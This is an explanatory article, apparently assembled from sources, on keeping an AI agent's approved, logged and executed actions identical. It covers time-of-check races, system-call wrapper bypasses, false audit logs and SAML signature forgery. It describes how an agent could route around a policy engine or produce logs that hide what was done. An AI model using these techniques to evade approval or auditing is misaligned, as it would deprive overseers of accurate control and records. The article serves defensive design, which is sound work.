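# Keeping the Approved, Logged and Executed Actions of an AI Agent Identical

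## The approved action, the logged action and the executed action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on other systems, for example by running commands, filling in web forms, sending email or moving money. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, calls the model, runs the tools specified in the model's output and usually writes the log. AI Engineer, a site for developers, similarly explains that the model outputs a proposed operation and its arguments, and ordinary application code performs the call if it is accepted.

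An organisation that lets an agent take actions with serious consequences will usually want to check each action beforehand and record it afterwards. Either a person or a policy engine can do the check. A policy engine is a program that decides whether to allow a proposed action, refuse it or send it to a person. Both the check and the record use descriptions of the action, here called action representations, such as a command string, a summary on a screen or a line in a log. The action itself happens in a shell, a browser or a server, and the way agents are ordinarily built does not guarantee that the descriptions match it.

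### One payment, five descriptions

Take an invented case. A joinery firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for £1,250 arrives from a merchant, Northgate Timber, and the model proposes to pay it. The proposal takes the form laid down in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, in which a tool call consists of a name and a set of arguments:

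```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier_id": "118",
    "amount": "1250.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "reference": "INV-2207"
  }
}
```

The harness extracts the amount, checks whether supplier 118 is on the firm's approved list, and passes both facts to the policy engine. A rule in the engine sends every payment above £1,000 to the finance manager. The manager sees a sentence with a button under it and presses it at 14:02. Four minutes later, the firm's payment queue runs. The harness sends the call to a payments server, which looks up the supplier's bank details and writes a new request in the bank's own format. The bank moves the money, and the harness adds a line to its log.

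| Place | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Model's proposal | `send_payment`, supplier 118, "1250.00", GBP, INV-2207 |
| Policy engine | payment; 1250; approved supplier: yes |
| Approval screen | Pay Northgate Timber £1,250.00 for invoice INV-2207? |
| Bank's server | transfer 125000 pence to account 20418837 |
| Log | 14:06:13 `send_payment` success |

No two rows are the same, although nothing has gone wrong. Each translation has a purpose: a manager cannot be expected to read raw data all day, and "supplier 118" means nothing to the bank. But the account number, which determines who gets the money, appears in only one row, and the manager approved the payment without seeing it. The account number and the amount are effect-setting arguments, the values that determine what an action does.

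### Three pairs

The approved, logged and executed actions give three pairs that can differ:

- Approved and executed: the manager approves £1,250 to Northgate Timber, and the bank pays someone else.
- Logged and executed: the log holds one payment, and the bank made two.
- Approved and logged: the manager approved £1,250, and the log records an approval of £12,500.

If all three descriptions cover the same values, a mismatch in one pair forces a mismatch in another, because the third description cannot match two that differ. Suppose the bank pays £12,500 after an approval of £1,250. If the log records £12,500, comparing it with the approval exposes the fault. A log of £1,250 hides the fault, and the harness will produce one if it copies the approved call into its records without checking what the bank paid. A log that omits the amount is compatible with both figures, so it cannot show which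 one was paid. Agreement between the log and the approval is therefore weak evidence about what the bank did.

### Four causes

The first cause is a change to stored data between approval and execution. In the four minutes between the manager's click and the transfer, someone edits the bank details stored under supplier 118. The payments server then looks up those details and sends the money to the new account. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a check on a resource whose state can change before use "in a way that invalidates the results of the check". The entry's textbook example is a program that checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name, which may by then point to a different file.

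MITRE recommends taking a lock before the check so that nothing can alter the resource until the use is over or, if that isn't possible, checking again afterwards. The entry's most basic advice is not to check before use at all, because the check creates a false sense of security. That is little help to a firm that wants a person's consent before money leaves. Watson (2015), in a set of Cambridge lecture slides called *Concurrency and security*, lists a similar fault in logging alongside time-of-check-to-time-of-use. In this fault, "time-of-audit-to-time-of-use", the log records one value and the system acts on another.

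Two programs can also interpret the same unchanged data differently. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, defines a parser differential as two or more parsers interpreting the same input in different ways. A parser is the part of a program that turns raw text into structured data. Differentials can occur with JSON, the format of the tool call above, because the JSON standard recommends but does not require that each name in an object be unique. If a call contains "amount" twice, first as 1250.00 and then as 12500.00, a policy engine may keep the first value and a payments server the last. Both would comply with the standard, but the firm would approve a payment of 1250.00 and send 12500.00.

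Parsers can agree on the structure of an input but interpret its meaning differently. Ali and Smith call these disagreements semantic differentials. For example, a program set up for British notation reads the amount "1.250" as one and a quarter, while a program set up for German notation reads it as one thousand two hundred and fifty. A related risk arises when a request deliberately carries the same value twice. The Model Context Protocol lets a server's developers mark a parameter for copying into a header, so that network equipment can act on it without parsing the request body. Any rule applied to the header then protects the body only as long as the two copies match.

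The third cause is that the screen or the log omits or misstates something. The approval screen above omitted the account number. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that the client (the harness's side of the connection) show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. The server supplies both the name that programs use to call a tool and an optional title for people to read, and the protocol does not ensure that the title is accurate. Ali and Smith extend the idea of a parser differential to people, because an attacker can craft input whose displayed version misleads a reader about what the computer will do with it. In one of their examples, the attacker named an embedded file so that, inside a warning box, the name read like part of the program's own assurance that the file was safe.

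Firms have good reasons to leave details out of logs, such as privacy and storage costs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for recording what AI software does, recommends logging the name of each tool an agent runs. It makes the arguments and the result "opt-in" and warns that they may contain sensitive information. A firm that keeps the defaults gets a log much like the last row of the table, which records a payment but not the payee or amount, so the log cannot settle a dispute about where the money went.

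Finally, an action can take a path that nobody checks or records. If the agent can run shell commands and read a file containing the key to the bank's interface, a short script can make a payment without calling `send_payment`. The policy engine checks only a request to run a script. If the payments server gets no reply from the bank and tries again, it may pay twice, while the harness logs only the single call it made. Logs can also miss tool calls that automatic recording does not cover. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add their own recording code for these calls, so the log is complete only if they do.

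### Canonical forms, hashes, signatures and chains

Some of these faults would be easy to catch if a program could simply compare two descriptions. The trouble is that one piece of data has many spellings. Swap the order of "amount" and "currency" in the tool call, or add a space, and the text differs while the payment does not. A canonical form is a single agreed way of writing such data. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, specify one for JSON. It removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the names at every level (leaving the order of lists alone) and gives each number one spelling, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. The payment comes out as a single line:

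```json
{"arguments":{"amount":"1250.00","currency":"GBP","reference":"INV-2207","supplier_id":"118"},"name":"send_payment"}
```

The scheme also forbids duplicate names, which prevents the double "amount" if every program involved enforces the rule. It converts numbers to a standard computer format that rounds them, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing any value that needs more precision as a string. But the scheme leaves strings unchanged, so "1250.00" and "1250.0" remain different although they represent the same sum. An accented letter in a payee's name can also have two encodings that look identical on a screen, and the scheme preserves whichever it receives. Every program must also use the same canonical form. Ali and Smith list differing canonical forms as a separate cause of parser differentials, and give the example of two web servers in a chain that standardized the same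 address by different rules.

Once the action is in canonical form, meaning there is only one way to write it, a program can compute its hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one digit of the payment will almost certainly change the hash, and a sound hash function leaves no practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. According to *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), the purpose of a hash is to detect whether a message has changed since the hash was computed. Without a canonical form, a different hash wouldn't show that the action itself had changed, because adding a space changes the hash just as adding a zero to the payment does.

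A digital signature identifies the signer, which a hash alone does not. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the result. According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards agency NIST, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. Both assurances cover only the signed bytes, not whether the signer understood them or whether the bank's server acted on them.

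A hash chain applies the fingerprint to a log. Each entry includes the hash of the one before. Here is a chain of two entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

```
Entry 1:  14:02:40  approved: supplier 118, GBP 1250.00
          previous hash: none
          (hash of entry 1 = 7c1e)

Entry 2:  14:06:13  send_payment: supplier 118, GBP 1250.00, success
          previous hash: 7c1e
          (hash of entry 2 = b940)
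```

The hashes are h₁ = H(e₁) and h₂ = H(e₂, h₁), where H is the hash function and e₁ and e₂ are the contents of the entries. If someone later changes the sum in entry 1 to 12500.00, its hash becomes, say, 05da, which no longer matches the 7c1e stored in entry 2. The forger can fix the mismatch by rewriting entry 2, but that changes entry 2's hash, b940. So the protection depends on someone having kept a copy of b940 where the forger can't change it. Otherwise, whoever controls the log can recompute the whole chain, and it will pass verification. Deleting entry 2 is even easier, because entry 1 is a valid chain on its own.

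A hash chain with an outside copy of its latest hash protects a log's integrity, so nobody can alter the recorded entries unnoticed. It does not ensure completeness (an entry for every event), because a payment that the harness never logged leaves no gap in the chain. The chain also does not correct an entry that was false from the start.

### The reference monitor, and what it leaves out

An old ideal in computer security for checking actions is the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) describes in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor compares every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, check every attempt without exception, and be small enough for people to test completely.

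The second requirement addresses unchecked paths. Anderson concludes from it that any program allowed to skip the check is part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and testable. By the same reasoning, if a harness could send a payment without consulting the policy engine, all of the harness's code would count as part of the checker. The example in the 1972 study was a Honeywell operating system that ran mostly with its memory checks suspended. Treating that system as the checker meant testing 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too many.

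Anderson assumes that communications between users and the system are properly protected, and leaves that protection outside the reference monitor. The approval screen is part of those communications, so even a flawless checker can exactly enforce a decision that the manager based on a misleading sentence.

Time is missing for a different reason. Anderson represents permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. The table shows whether an access is allowed but leaves out the interval between the check and the access, in effect treating them as one event. Watson compares a real type of checker with the three requirements and objects that the model has "No time axis". Real operations take several steps, and other programs run between them. A checker can be tamper-proof, unavoidable and small, and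 still approve a value that is no longer there when the operation runs. When a person must approve the action, the interval grows from microseconds to minutes or hours.

### Identical bytes and identical effects

One fix is to store the exact bytes the manager approved and send only those. This keeps the arguments from changing, but their meaning can still change. Watson distinguishes syntactic races, in which the checker and the executing system receive different values, from semantic races, in which they receive the same values but interpret them differently. The edited supplier record was a semantic race, because the call, including "supplier_id": "118", was identical at 14:02 and 14:06 while the record it referred to had changed.

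Tool calls are prone to this kind of fault because they often refer to things by name. The Model Context Protocol suggests that a server that stores something between calls, such as a shopping basket, return an identifier for the model to use in later calls. A call to pay for basket `bsk_a1b2c3` then has the same bytes, and the same hash, whether the basket holds a box of screws or a van. Repeated calls cause a similar problem, because a second copy of the approved payment has identical bytes but moves another £1,250 unless the bank's server detects the duplicate.

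Different bytes can also have the same effect. The payments server converted "1250.00" pounds to 125000 pence, so the bytes the bank received didn't match those the manager had approved, but the payment was correct. A program that compared the call at 14:02 with the call at 14:06 would have passed both this payment and the one to the altered account. A program that compared the approved call with the bank's request would have flagged both, raising a false alarm over the correct payment. A canonical form wouldn't prevent that false alarm, because it removes only differences in how the same value is written and has no rule for converting pounds to pence.

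The firm can narrow the gap by resolving names before approval, so that the manager sees account 20418837 and the server is allowed to pay only that account. Some of the effect will still depend on conditions at execution. If Northgate had invoiced in euros, the cost in pounds would depend on the exchange rate when the bank processed the transfer, which would not yet have been set when the manager approved the payment.

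## System-call wrappers: arguments that change after they are checked or logged

Operating systems had this problem decades before AI agents, and their designers have tried several remedies. The simplest case is MITRE's textbook example, a program that checks a file and then opens it by name. In Unix and similar systems such as Linux, another program can make that name lead to a different file between the two steps. One way is to replace the original file with a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another path.

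Some Unix programs run with the permissions of their owner, not of the person who starts them. Such a program can open files that its user may not, so it needs to check what the user is allowed to read. Unix added the `access` call for this in 1979, and programmers wrote `access` followed by `open`. Dean and Hu (2004) write in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* that this sequence has always been vulnerable to a race (a fault that depends on which of two programs acts first). They quote the manual pages of two later systems, which describe `access` as "a potential security hole" that programmers should never use.

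*TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, by Wei and Pu, describes a mail program that runs with full administrator powers. The program checks that a mailbox is an ordinary file and then appends new messages to it. If the mailbox's owner replaces the mailbox with a link to the system's password file between the two steps, the program adds the messages to the password file, and a suitably worded message creates an administrator account.

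Wei and Pu also counted the ways this can happen in Linux. They found 224 pairs of file operations that accept a name, where the first establishes something about a file and the second relies on it. By their classification, only 44 of these pairs begin with an explicit check. The other 180 begin with an operation that changes or uses a file. For example, a program may delete a file and then create a new one, assuming that the name is free. MITRE's advice not to check before use would therefore leave most of the pairs in place.

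Each of the 224 pairs could cause a fault, but most programs that contain one are harmless because no untrusted user can tamper with the file. Wei and Pu monitored about 130 common Linux utilities and found five potential faults, some in widely used text editors. They also found 20 public advisories about such races between 2000 and 2004, and in 11 of those cases an attacker could gain administrator privileges.

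Checking more often does not remove the race. Dean and Hu proved this for programs that can check permission only by name, assuming that no check also returns a handle that stays bound to the file and that the attacker can win every race. The attacker puts a permitted file in place before each check and a forbidden one before every other operation, so every check passes and the program detects no inconsistency. The argument also applies to anything else that a program cannot check and acquire in one indivisible step.

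Repetition can still make an attack less likely. Dean and Hu propose repeating the check and the open k more times and testing that each round opened the same file. An attacker must then win at least 2k + 1 races. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability p, the chance of success is roughly p^(2k+1), or one in ten million for p = 0.1 and k = 3. Dean and Hu concede that independence is unrealistic, and an attacker who could synchronise with the program would bring p close to 1. The method also requires operations that are harmless to repeat, so it would not suit a payment.

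### Wrappers and their copy of the rules

To reach the disk or the network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In the 1990s and 2000s, many security tools placed a wrapper around these calls. The wrapper intercepts a request, compares it with a policy, and refuses it, alters it or lets the kernel carry it out. It can also write a log entry before or after the call. Developers liked wrappers because they could add one without changing the kernel's source code, and most commercial antivirus products used them.

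*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong over several versions of Janus, a system-call wrapper that confines an untrusted application. When the application asks to open a file, a small kernel module puts the application to sleep and notifies a separate monitoring program. The monitor checks the request against its policy and answers "allow" or "deny". If the answer is "allow", the kernel resumes the original call.

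To interpret requests, Janus's monitor relied on its own partial copy of the kernel's records. One policy let a web server accept connections on a certain port under the network protocol TCP but not under UDP. When the application created a connection point, Janus recorded its protocol under the number the kernel had assigned. But Unix also lets a program close one number and reuse it as a duplicate of another. Janus did not track this, so its table could list number 7 as TCP after it had become UDP, and the monitor would approve a call that the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and several other people had read it, yet the mistake went unnoticed for years until a rewrite exposed it. The fix was to query the kernel for the protocol each time.

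Janus also reimplemented some of the kernel's rules incorrectly. A policy that names `/tmp/foo` must apply when an application calls the same file `../foo`, so Janus converted each path to a canonical form before checking it. The right conversion depends on details such as which directory is the top of the file system, which can differ between the application and the monitor. Some paths refer to "the current process", so they resolve differently for the monitor and the application. Such mismatches are parser differentials between the monitor and the kernel. Garfinkel avoided them by calling the kernel's own conversion code on the application's behalf, which also made the policy engine several hundred lines shorter.

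Garfinkel lists four other kinds of pitfall, including races and indirect paths. For example, an application forbidden to open files can still create one by crashing, because the system may save a copy of its memory to disk. Partial bans on a complicated interface also tend to leave ways around them. Garfinkel tried to stop link races by forbidding applications to create links to protected files, but links that already existed remained. A ban on creating or renaming any link failed because an application could rename the directory that held one. Refusing to open links protected only the last part of a path.

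The remaining pitfall is that denying a system call can do harm. Many programs start with administrator powers and make a system call to give them up. If a wrapper denies that call and the program does not check the result, the program keeps running with those powers.

### Two copies of one argument

Watson's 2007 paper, *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, focuses on races between the wrapper and the kernel, which arise from how programs pass arguments. Simple values such as numbers are passed in the call itself, and the kernel copies them once, so the wrapper and the kernel use the same copy. Longer values, including file paths and network addresses, stay in the program's own memory, and the call carries only a pointer to them. The wrapper follows the pointer and makes a copy to inspect, and the kernel later follows the same pointer and makes its own copy. Between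 the two copies, another part of the program can change the value.

This is a syntactic race. A semantic race can occur even if the argument stays the same. Garfinkel gives the example of two threads (strands of one program that run at the same time) that share a current directory. One thread requests to open `shadow` while the directory is `/tmp`, and the monitor approves. The other thread then changes the directory to `/etc`, so the kernel opens `/etc/shadow`, the protected password file.

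Watson sorted the faults by what the wrapper had done before the value changed. The examples below come from wrappers supplied with the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK), one of the systems he examined.

| Gap | Wrapper's job | Result of the race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of check to time of use | Allow only programs on an approved list | The kernel runs a program that is not on the list |
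| Time of audit to time of use | Record the network connections a program makes | The log holds a false address |
| Time of replacement to time of use | Substitute encrypted data before the kernel writes it | The kernel writes unencrypted data |

He demonstrated the faults on some of the GSWTK wrappers and inspected the rest. Of the 23 available for Unix systems, 16 had at least one vulnerability. The other seven included one that counted calls and one that denied all administrator operations, neither of which depended on values in the program's memory.

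Watson also tested Systrace, which came with the OpenBSD and NetBSD operating systems, under policies from Sysjail and a prerelease version of Sudo. Sysjail was a tool meant to confine programs, even those with administrator powers. Watson got a program past its network restrictions, and according to his later lecture slides, Sysjail was no longer available after the flaws became public. Sudo is a common tool that lets users run permitted commands with someone else's rights. A third system, CerbNG, already had defences against changing arguments, but these were flawed, and Watson defeated both checks and logging in the rules that came with it.

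The gap in Sudo lasted over 430,000 processor cycles, about an eighth of a millisecond on Watson's machine. In GSWTK it was often between 5,000 and 15,000 cycles, or a few millionths of a second. Even with gaps this short, the attacks worked every time on both systems, so making a wrapper faster is a poor defence, at least against a program that can choose when to act.

### A false log that nobody edited

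The Sudo policy logged the commands started by any program that a user launched through Sudo. Watson replaced the command text after the wrapper read it but before the kernel did, so the wrapper logged one command while the kernel ran another. He described the effect as "masking all further attacker activity in the audit trail".

The wrapper logged what it had read, and nobody tampered with the entry afterwards. A hash chain would still have verified the entry, because it was false from the start. Comparing the log with the approval would not have helped either if both came from the wrapper's copy.

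A wrapper that logs a call after it finishes can still record the wrong arguments. It usually rereads the arguments from the program's memory, and the program may have changed them since the kernel made its copy. The connection-recording wrapper in the table failed this way when the kernel connected to one address and the wrapper then read a different one. An entry logged after the call is accurate only if it comes from the values the kernel used.

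The same fault can defeat intrusion detectors, which look for suspicious patterns in a program's calls. Several of the vulnerable GSWTK wrappers supplied data to such detectors. If a wrapper reports a harmless file name instead of the one actually used, the detector won't react, however good its rules are. Watson knew of no earlier research on this gap between audit and use, although work on the gap between check and use went back to the 1970s.

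Current tools still have to deal with this problem. *Secure Tracing and Race Conditions*, part of Aqua Security's documentation for the Linux monitoring tool Tracee, gives an example in which a program asks to run `/bin/ls`, which lists files. Tracee reads and reports that path, but the program changes it before the kernel acts, so the kernel runs `/bin/bash`, a command shell. Aqua Security recommends collecting a second event from the point where the kernel makes its own security check. If the two events name different programs, someone has probably interfered. Comparing them detects the change but does not prevent it, and it works only for operators who collect both events.

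### Four remedies

One remedy is to copy the arguments once into memory that the program cannot alter, and make both the wrapper and the kernel use that copy. In a later version of Janus, the kernel module copied paths and network addresses into a protected buffer and redirected the kernel to read them from there. This code took up about a quarter of the module, and a mistake in the redirection could have given an untrusted program access to the kernel's memory.

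Versions that take less work have worked less well. CerbNG left the arguments in place and marked their memory read-only during the call. Watson found ways around this, and even a perfect version would disrupt legitimate programs that need to change other data in the same block of memory. Systrace copied the arguments to a reserved area of the program's own memory, where another thread of the same program could still change them.

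Linux now offers a filter called seccomp, which avoids the race because its rules can examine the values passed with a call but cannot follow pointers, as Linux kernel documentation explains. A seccomp rule can therefore stop a program from opening files altogether, but it cannot distinguish one path from another.

Copying the arguments once prevents only syntactic races, in which the arguments themselves change. A protected copy of the path `/tmp/foo` stays the same even if someone turns that path into a link to another file, just as "supplier 118" stayed the same when the bank details behind it changed.

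For files, a program can avoid that problem by opening the file first, examining what it has opened, and then working only through the descriptor, a number from the kernel that refers to the open file itself. Renaming the file or replacing it with a link does not affect the descriptor. Dean and Hu describe a way to apply this to the old `access` problem. The powerful program starts a helper that permanently gives up its extra powers and tries to open the file as the ordinary user. If that succeeds, the helper passes back the open descriptor. The drawbacks are that starting a helper adds overhead and that Unix systems differ in how programs give up powers.

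A descriptor fixes which file the program will use, but someone else with write permission can still change the file's contents after the check. The check may also need information that the descriptor lacks, since a user's access to a file depends partly on the directories along its path, and the open file has no record of those. Withdrawing permission is harder too, because a program that already holds a descriptor can keep using it. Threads can also share a table of descriptors, so one thread can make descriptor number 7, for example, refer to something else after it is checked and before another thread uses it.

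The kernel can also do the checking at the point of use. Security frameworks such as Linux Security Modules and FreeBSD's TrustedBSD framework call the policy from inside the kernel. In the strictest form, the kernel locks an object, checks it, uses it and only then releases the lock, so nothing can change the protected information between the check and the use. The simplest fix Dean and Hu could see for the `access` race also checks at the point of use, through an option that makes `open` apply the ordinary user's permissions as it opens the file.

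Watson favoured this approach but did not think it eliminated races, because policy authors still have to use the locks correctly. The protection also weakens if the kernel has to consult an outside program, since it cannot safely hold some locks while it waits for an answer. A person's approval would take far longer, so a firm cannot lock its supplier records in this way whenever it waits for a manager to respond.

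### Letting the checker perform the action

*Ostia*, by Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, has a trusted component perform the action instead of the untrusted program. The paper calls this component an "agent", in an older sense unrelated to language models; "broker" is clearer here. A small kernel module blocks every call that would let the confined program directly obtain a file or a network connection. Code inside the program turns each such call into a request to the broker. The broker checks the request against the policy, opens the file itself and passes back the descriptor.

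Because the broker both checks and carries out each request, it can work from a single copy in its own memory. The confined program can change its own copy without affecting what the broker opens. A log written by the broker from the same copy would also avoid the syntactic version of the audit gap. The design needed about 200 lines of kernel code, compared with 1,400 for the later Janus, and it could run multithreaded programs, which Janus could not do safely.

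The broker is still vulnerable to races over file names, because a link can change between its check and its `open`, so it has to open files with the same care as any other program. Ostia also doesn't check reads and writes on a descriptor it has handed over. These go straight to the kernel, partly for speed, so the broker can identify which file a program opened but not what the program wrote there.

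Opening a file took 31 microseconds under Ostia and 4 without it, but most programs spend little of their time opening files. A web server, a decompression program and an audio encoder each slowed by less than 1 per cent. Of the whole tasks that Garfinkel and colleagues measured, building a program from source code slowed the most, taking 24.5 per cent longer.

Linux has since added a facility that can work in much the same way. It pauses a program's call and notifies a supervisor, which can perform the operation itself and place the resulting descriptor in the program. The supervisor can also inspect the arguments and tell the kernel to continue with the original call. This second option brings back the race between two copies, because arguments in memory can change after the supervisor copies them and before the kernel does. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the facility as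 "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". A developer who overlooks the warning could build an insecure checker that passes every ordinary test.

### Missed calls

All of these designs assume that the wrapper sees every relevant call. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on two recent tools, zpoline and lazypoline, which rewrite a program's machine instructions so that its system calls pass through monitoring code. They found five classes of fault. Both tools load their monitoring code as a library inside the program, and even `ls` makes more than 100 system calls before that library is ready. If a program starts another one without passing on the setting that loads the library, the new program runs unmonitored. One of the researchers' own test utilities did this by accident. The tools could also mistake data for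 an instruction and overwrite it.

Their replacement, K23, first runs the program on harmless inputs to find which instructions make system calls. In normal use, a slower Linux tracing facility monitors the program while it starts up. K23 then rewrites only the instructions found in the trial run and catches any others with a fallback. In its default form, K23 made a nearly empty system call take 28 per cent longer, while web servers and databases ran at about 98.6 per cent of their usual speed. Intercepting every call with the fallback alone made the same call 15 times slower.

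K23 addresses whether every system call is intercepted, not Watson's problem of changing arguments. Its performance tests used monitoring code that only passed each call on to the kernel. A policy checker built on K23 would still need to copy a file path into protected memory and make the kernel use that copy. Otherwise, it could intercept every call and still approve or log a path that the kernel never opened.

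## SAML single sign-on: a valid signature and a different message

The attacks on system-call wrappers worked because a program could change an argument after the check. Verifying a digital signature detects any change to the signed bytes, but software can still verify one part of a message and act on another. Faults of this kind have recurred for nearly two decades in SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a standard that lets people sign in to many websites through their employer's login system.

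Suppose an employee of the joinery firm opens an online accounting service. The service sends her browser to the firm's identity provider, a server that checks who she is. The identity provider issues a signed response in XML, a text format that stores data in named elements nested inside one another. The response contains an assertion. *Sign in as anyone*, published by the software hosting service GitHub, explains that the only important information in an assertion is often a username or an email address. Her browser carries the response to the accounting service, which verifies the signature and logs her in as that user. Without the signature, she could edit the response on the way and log in as the finance manager. GitHub processes about a million SAML messages every business day.

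### Canonical XML and the two-step signature

A signature covers exact bytes, but most programs don't keep the bytes of an XML message. They parse it into a tree and may later write the tree back out, losing details such as the order of the attributes inside a tag. *XML Signature Syntax and Processing Version 1.1* (Bartel, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) points out that even plain text has at least three common ways to end a line. The signer and the verifier therefore both convert the data to a canonical form before computing a hash. The signature names the conversion method so both sides can use the same one.

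An XML signature covers the assertion only indirectly. The signer hashes the assertion and puts the hash, called the digest, in a small block named SignedInfo, then converts that block to canonical form and signs it.

Write A for the assertion, S for the SignedInfo block, c for the conversion to canonical form and H for the hash function. The verifier has to establish two things:

- The signature is valid for c(S).
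- H(c(A)) equals the digest stored in S.

The assertion is genuine only if the same block S passes both tests.

In SAML the signature usually sits inside the element it covers, so the verifier has to take it out before hashing the rest. The verifier also has to parse an untrusted message to find the signature it needs to decide whether to trust that message. GitHub traces many SAML faults to this circular arrangement.

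### Two parsers in one check

Ruby-saml is an open-source library that adds SAML login to Ruby websites. In 2024 GitHub was considering replacing its own SAML code with the library and invited outside researchers to look for faults. One of them, known as ahacker1, and Peter Stöckli of GitHub's security team both noticed that the library read each response with two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri. GitHub thinks the developers had added Nokogiri to produce the canonical form, which REXML could not produce.

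Both parsers took part in checking the signature. Each comparison used one value from Nokogiri and one from REXML:

| Comparison | Taken from Nokogiri | Taken from REXML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the signature valid? | SignedInfo block | Signature value |
| Does the hash match? | Assertion | Digest |

This works as long as both parsers find the same signature in the message. The researchers showed that the parsers could find different signatures, a parser differential inside a single library. Nokogiri could return a genuine SignedInfo block, which matched the genuine signature value, while REXML took the digest from a different, unsigned block. An attacker could choose that digest to match a forged assertion. Both comparisons then succeeded, but each used a different block S.

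Anyone with one valid signature from an organisation's key could therefore log in as any of its users. An ordinary employee receives such a signature at every login, and some identity providers publish signed configuration files that would also work. GitHub found that GitLab, another site for software projects, was exploitable. GitHub Security Lab's advisory lists two flaws with essentially the same cause. The one ahacker1 found (CVE-2025-25291) depended on how the parsers handled document type declarations, an old XML feature for defining a document's structure. The one Stöckli found (CVE-2025-25292) depended on namespaces, the labels that distinguish elements with the same name.

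GitHub knew of no reliable trace that an attack would leave, and advised organisations to look for logins from unexpected network addresses. The service's log would presumably have shown an ordinary login by the impersonated user, because the service had accepted the forged name.

GitHub received a working attack from ahacker1 on 4 November 2024. Eight days later, Stöckli found a second one that made the planned countermeasures useless. The fixed versions, listed in OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* as 1.12.4 and 1.18.0, came out in March 2025. Removing one parser would have broken programs that relied on the library, so the initial fix kept both. GitHub thought the more fundamental fault was that the two comparisons were not linked. If the library had taken the digest from the same SignedInfo block it used to check the signature, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers.

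The fix in 1.12.4 was incomplete. That version rejected document type declarations and malformed XML, which stopped an earlier attack, but the two parsers could still interpret the same document differently. *CVE-2025-66567* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, confirms that the flaw remained in 1.12.4 and that 1.18.0 fixes it. An organisation on the older release line could have installed the March update promptly and still been open to forged logins.

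### When canonicalization returns nothing

In December 2025, the security company PortSwigger published follow-up research by Zakhar Fedotkin, *The Fragile Lock*, which also describes a failure in canonicalization itself. Nokogiri relies on the widely used library libxml2 to produce the canonical form, and the conversion fails on some inputs. When it did, Nokogiri returned an empty string instead of stopping, and ruby-saml hashed the empty string as if it were the assertion.

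In the notation above, c(A) was empty whatever A contained, so H(c(A)) was always the hash of an empty string, which is publicly known. The second comparison could therefore succeed regardless of the username. PortSwigger showed that an attacker could combine this with the disagreement between parsers to make a response that passed the signature check no matter how its claims were altered.

The CVE Program's *ruby-saml Libxml2 Canonicalization errors can bypass Digest/Signature validation* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to ruby-saml treating the empty string "as if canonicalization succeeded". Version 1.18.0 fixes it. The same failure affected PHP libraries. SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) attributes it to a bug in libxml2 and told users to update the component that checks signatures. Whichever library is at fault, the one that calls for canonicalization can guard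 against the bypass by rejecting the message when canonicalization fails. PortSwigger found that two other tools, the XMLSec Library and Shibboleth's xmlsectool, were not vulnerable.

Related faults have continued to appear. *CVE-2025-54419* (Trojanowska-Korepta, 2026) traces one in the Node-SAML library to a departure from the canonicalization rules combined with a parser differential. In May 2026, OSV's *GHSA-c3m2-jqmq-pvp3* (2026) recorded one in authentik, an open-source identity provider, that let a user reuse a valid signed assertion to log in as someone else. According to Cyber Security News' *Claude AI Finds SAML Security Flaws*, a researcher at Oblique Security used Anthropic's Claude model to find authentication bypasses in four projects. In three, the software verified a signature on one element and took the user's identity from another, a fault called signature wrapping.

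### Using only what the signature covered

The remedy is in the XML signature standard. Bartel and colleagues state the principle that "only what is signed is secure". A signature does not protect anything that the software removes before hashing, or an unsigned envelope around the signed part. They add that anyone who relies on a signature should use the converted data, not the original message. If the conversion changes capital letters to lowercase, for example, an attacker could change the capitals in the original without affecting the signature. A program that went back to the original might then select a different element.

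A library that returns only "valid" or "invalid" makes this rule hard to follow, because the application must find the signed data itself. *XML Signature Best Practices* (Hirsch and Datta, 2013) recommends that the library also return what it verified. The library can return the exact bytes it hashed, which show what the signature covered. But an application can't easily compare those bytes with what it expected, because it would have to reproduce them exactly. The library can instead return the XML elements as they stood just before the final conversion. These are easier to compare, but this method is more complicated and doesn't work for binary data.

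Returning the verified data also avoids a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. An XML signature can cover content stored at a web address, which the library downloads to check the hash. If the application then downloads the content again, it may receive something different. It can avoid this by using the library's copy.

The application still has to confirm that the signature covers the content it will act on. In one of Hirsch and Datta's examples, a document contains two approvals, and the signature covers only the one in a side element. An application that checks only the name of the signed element could accept the signature and then act on the unsigned approval. Hirsch and Datta recommend checking the element's position as well as its name, and signing the whole document where practical.

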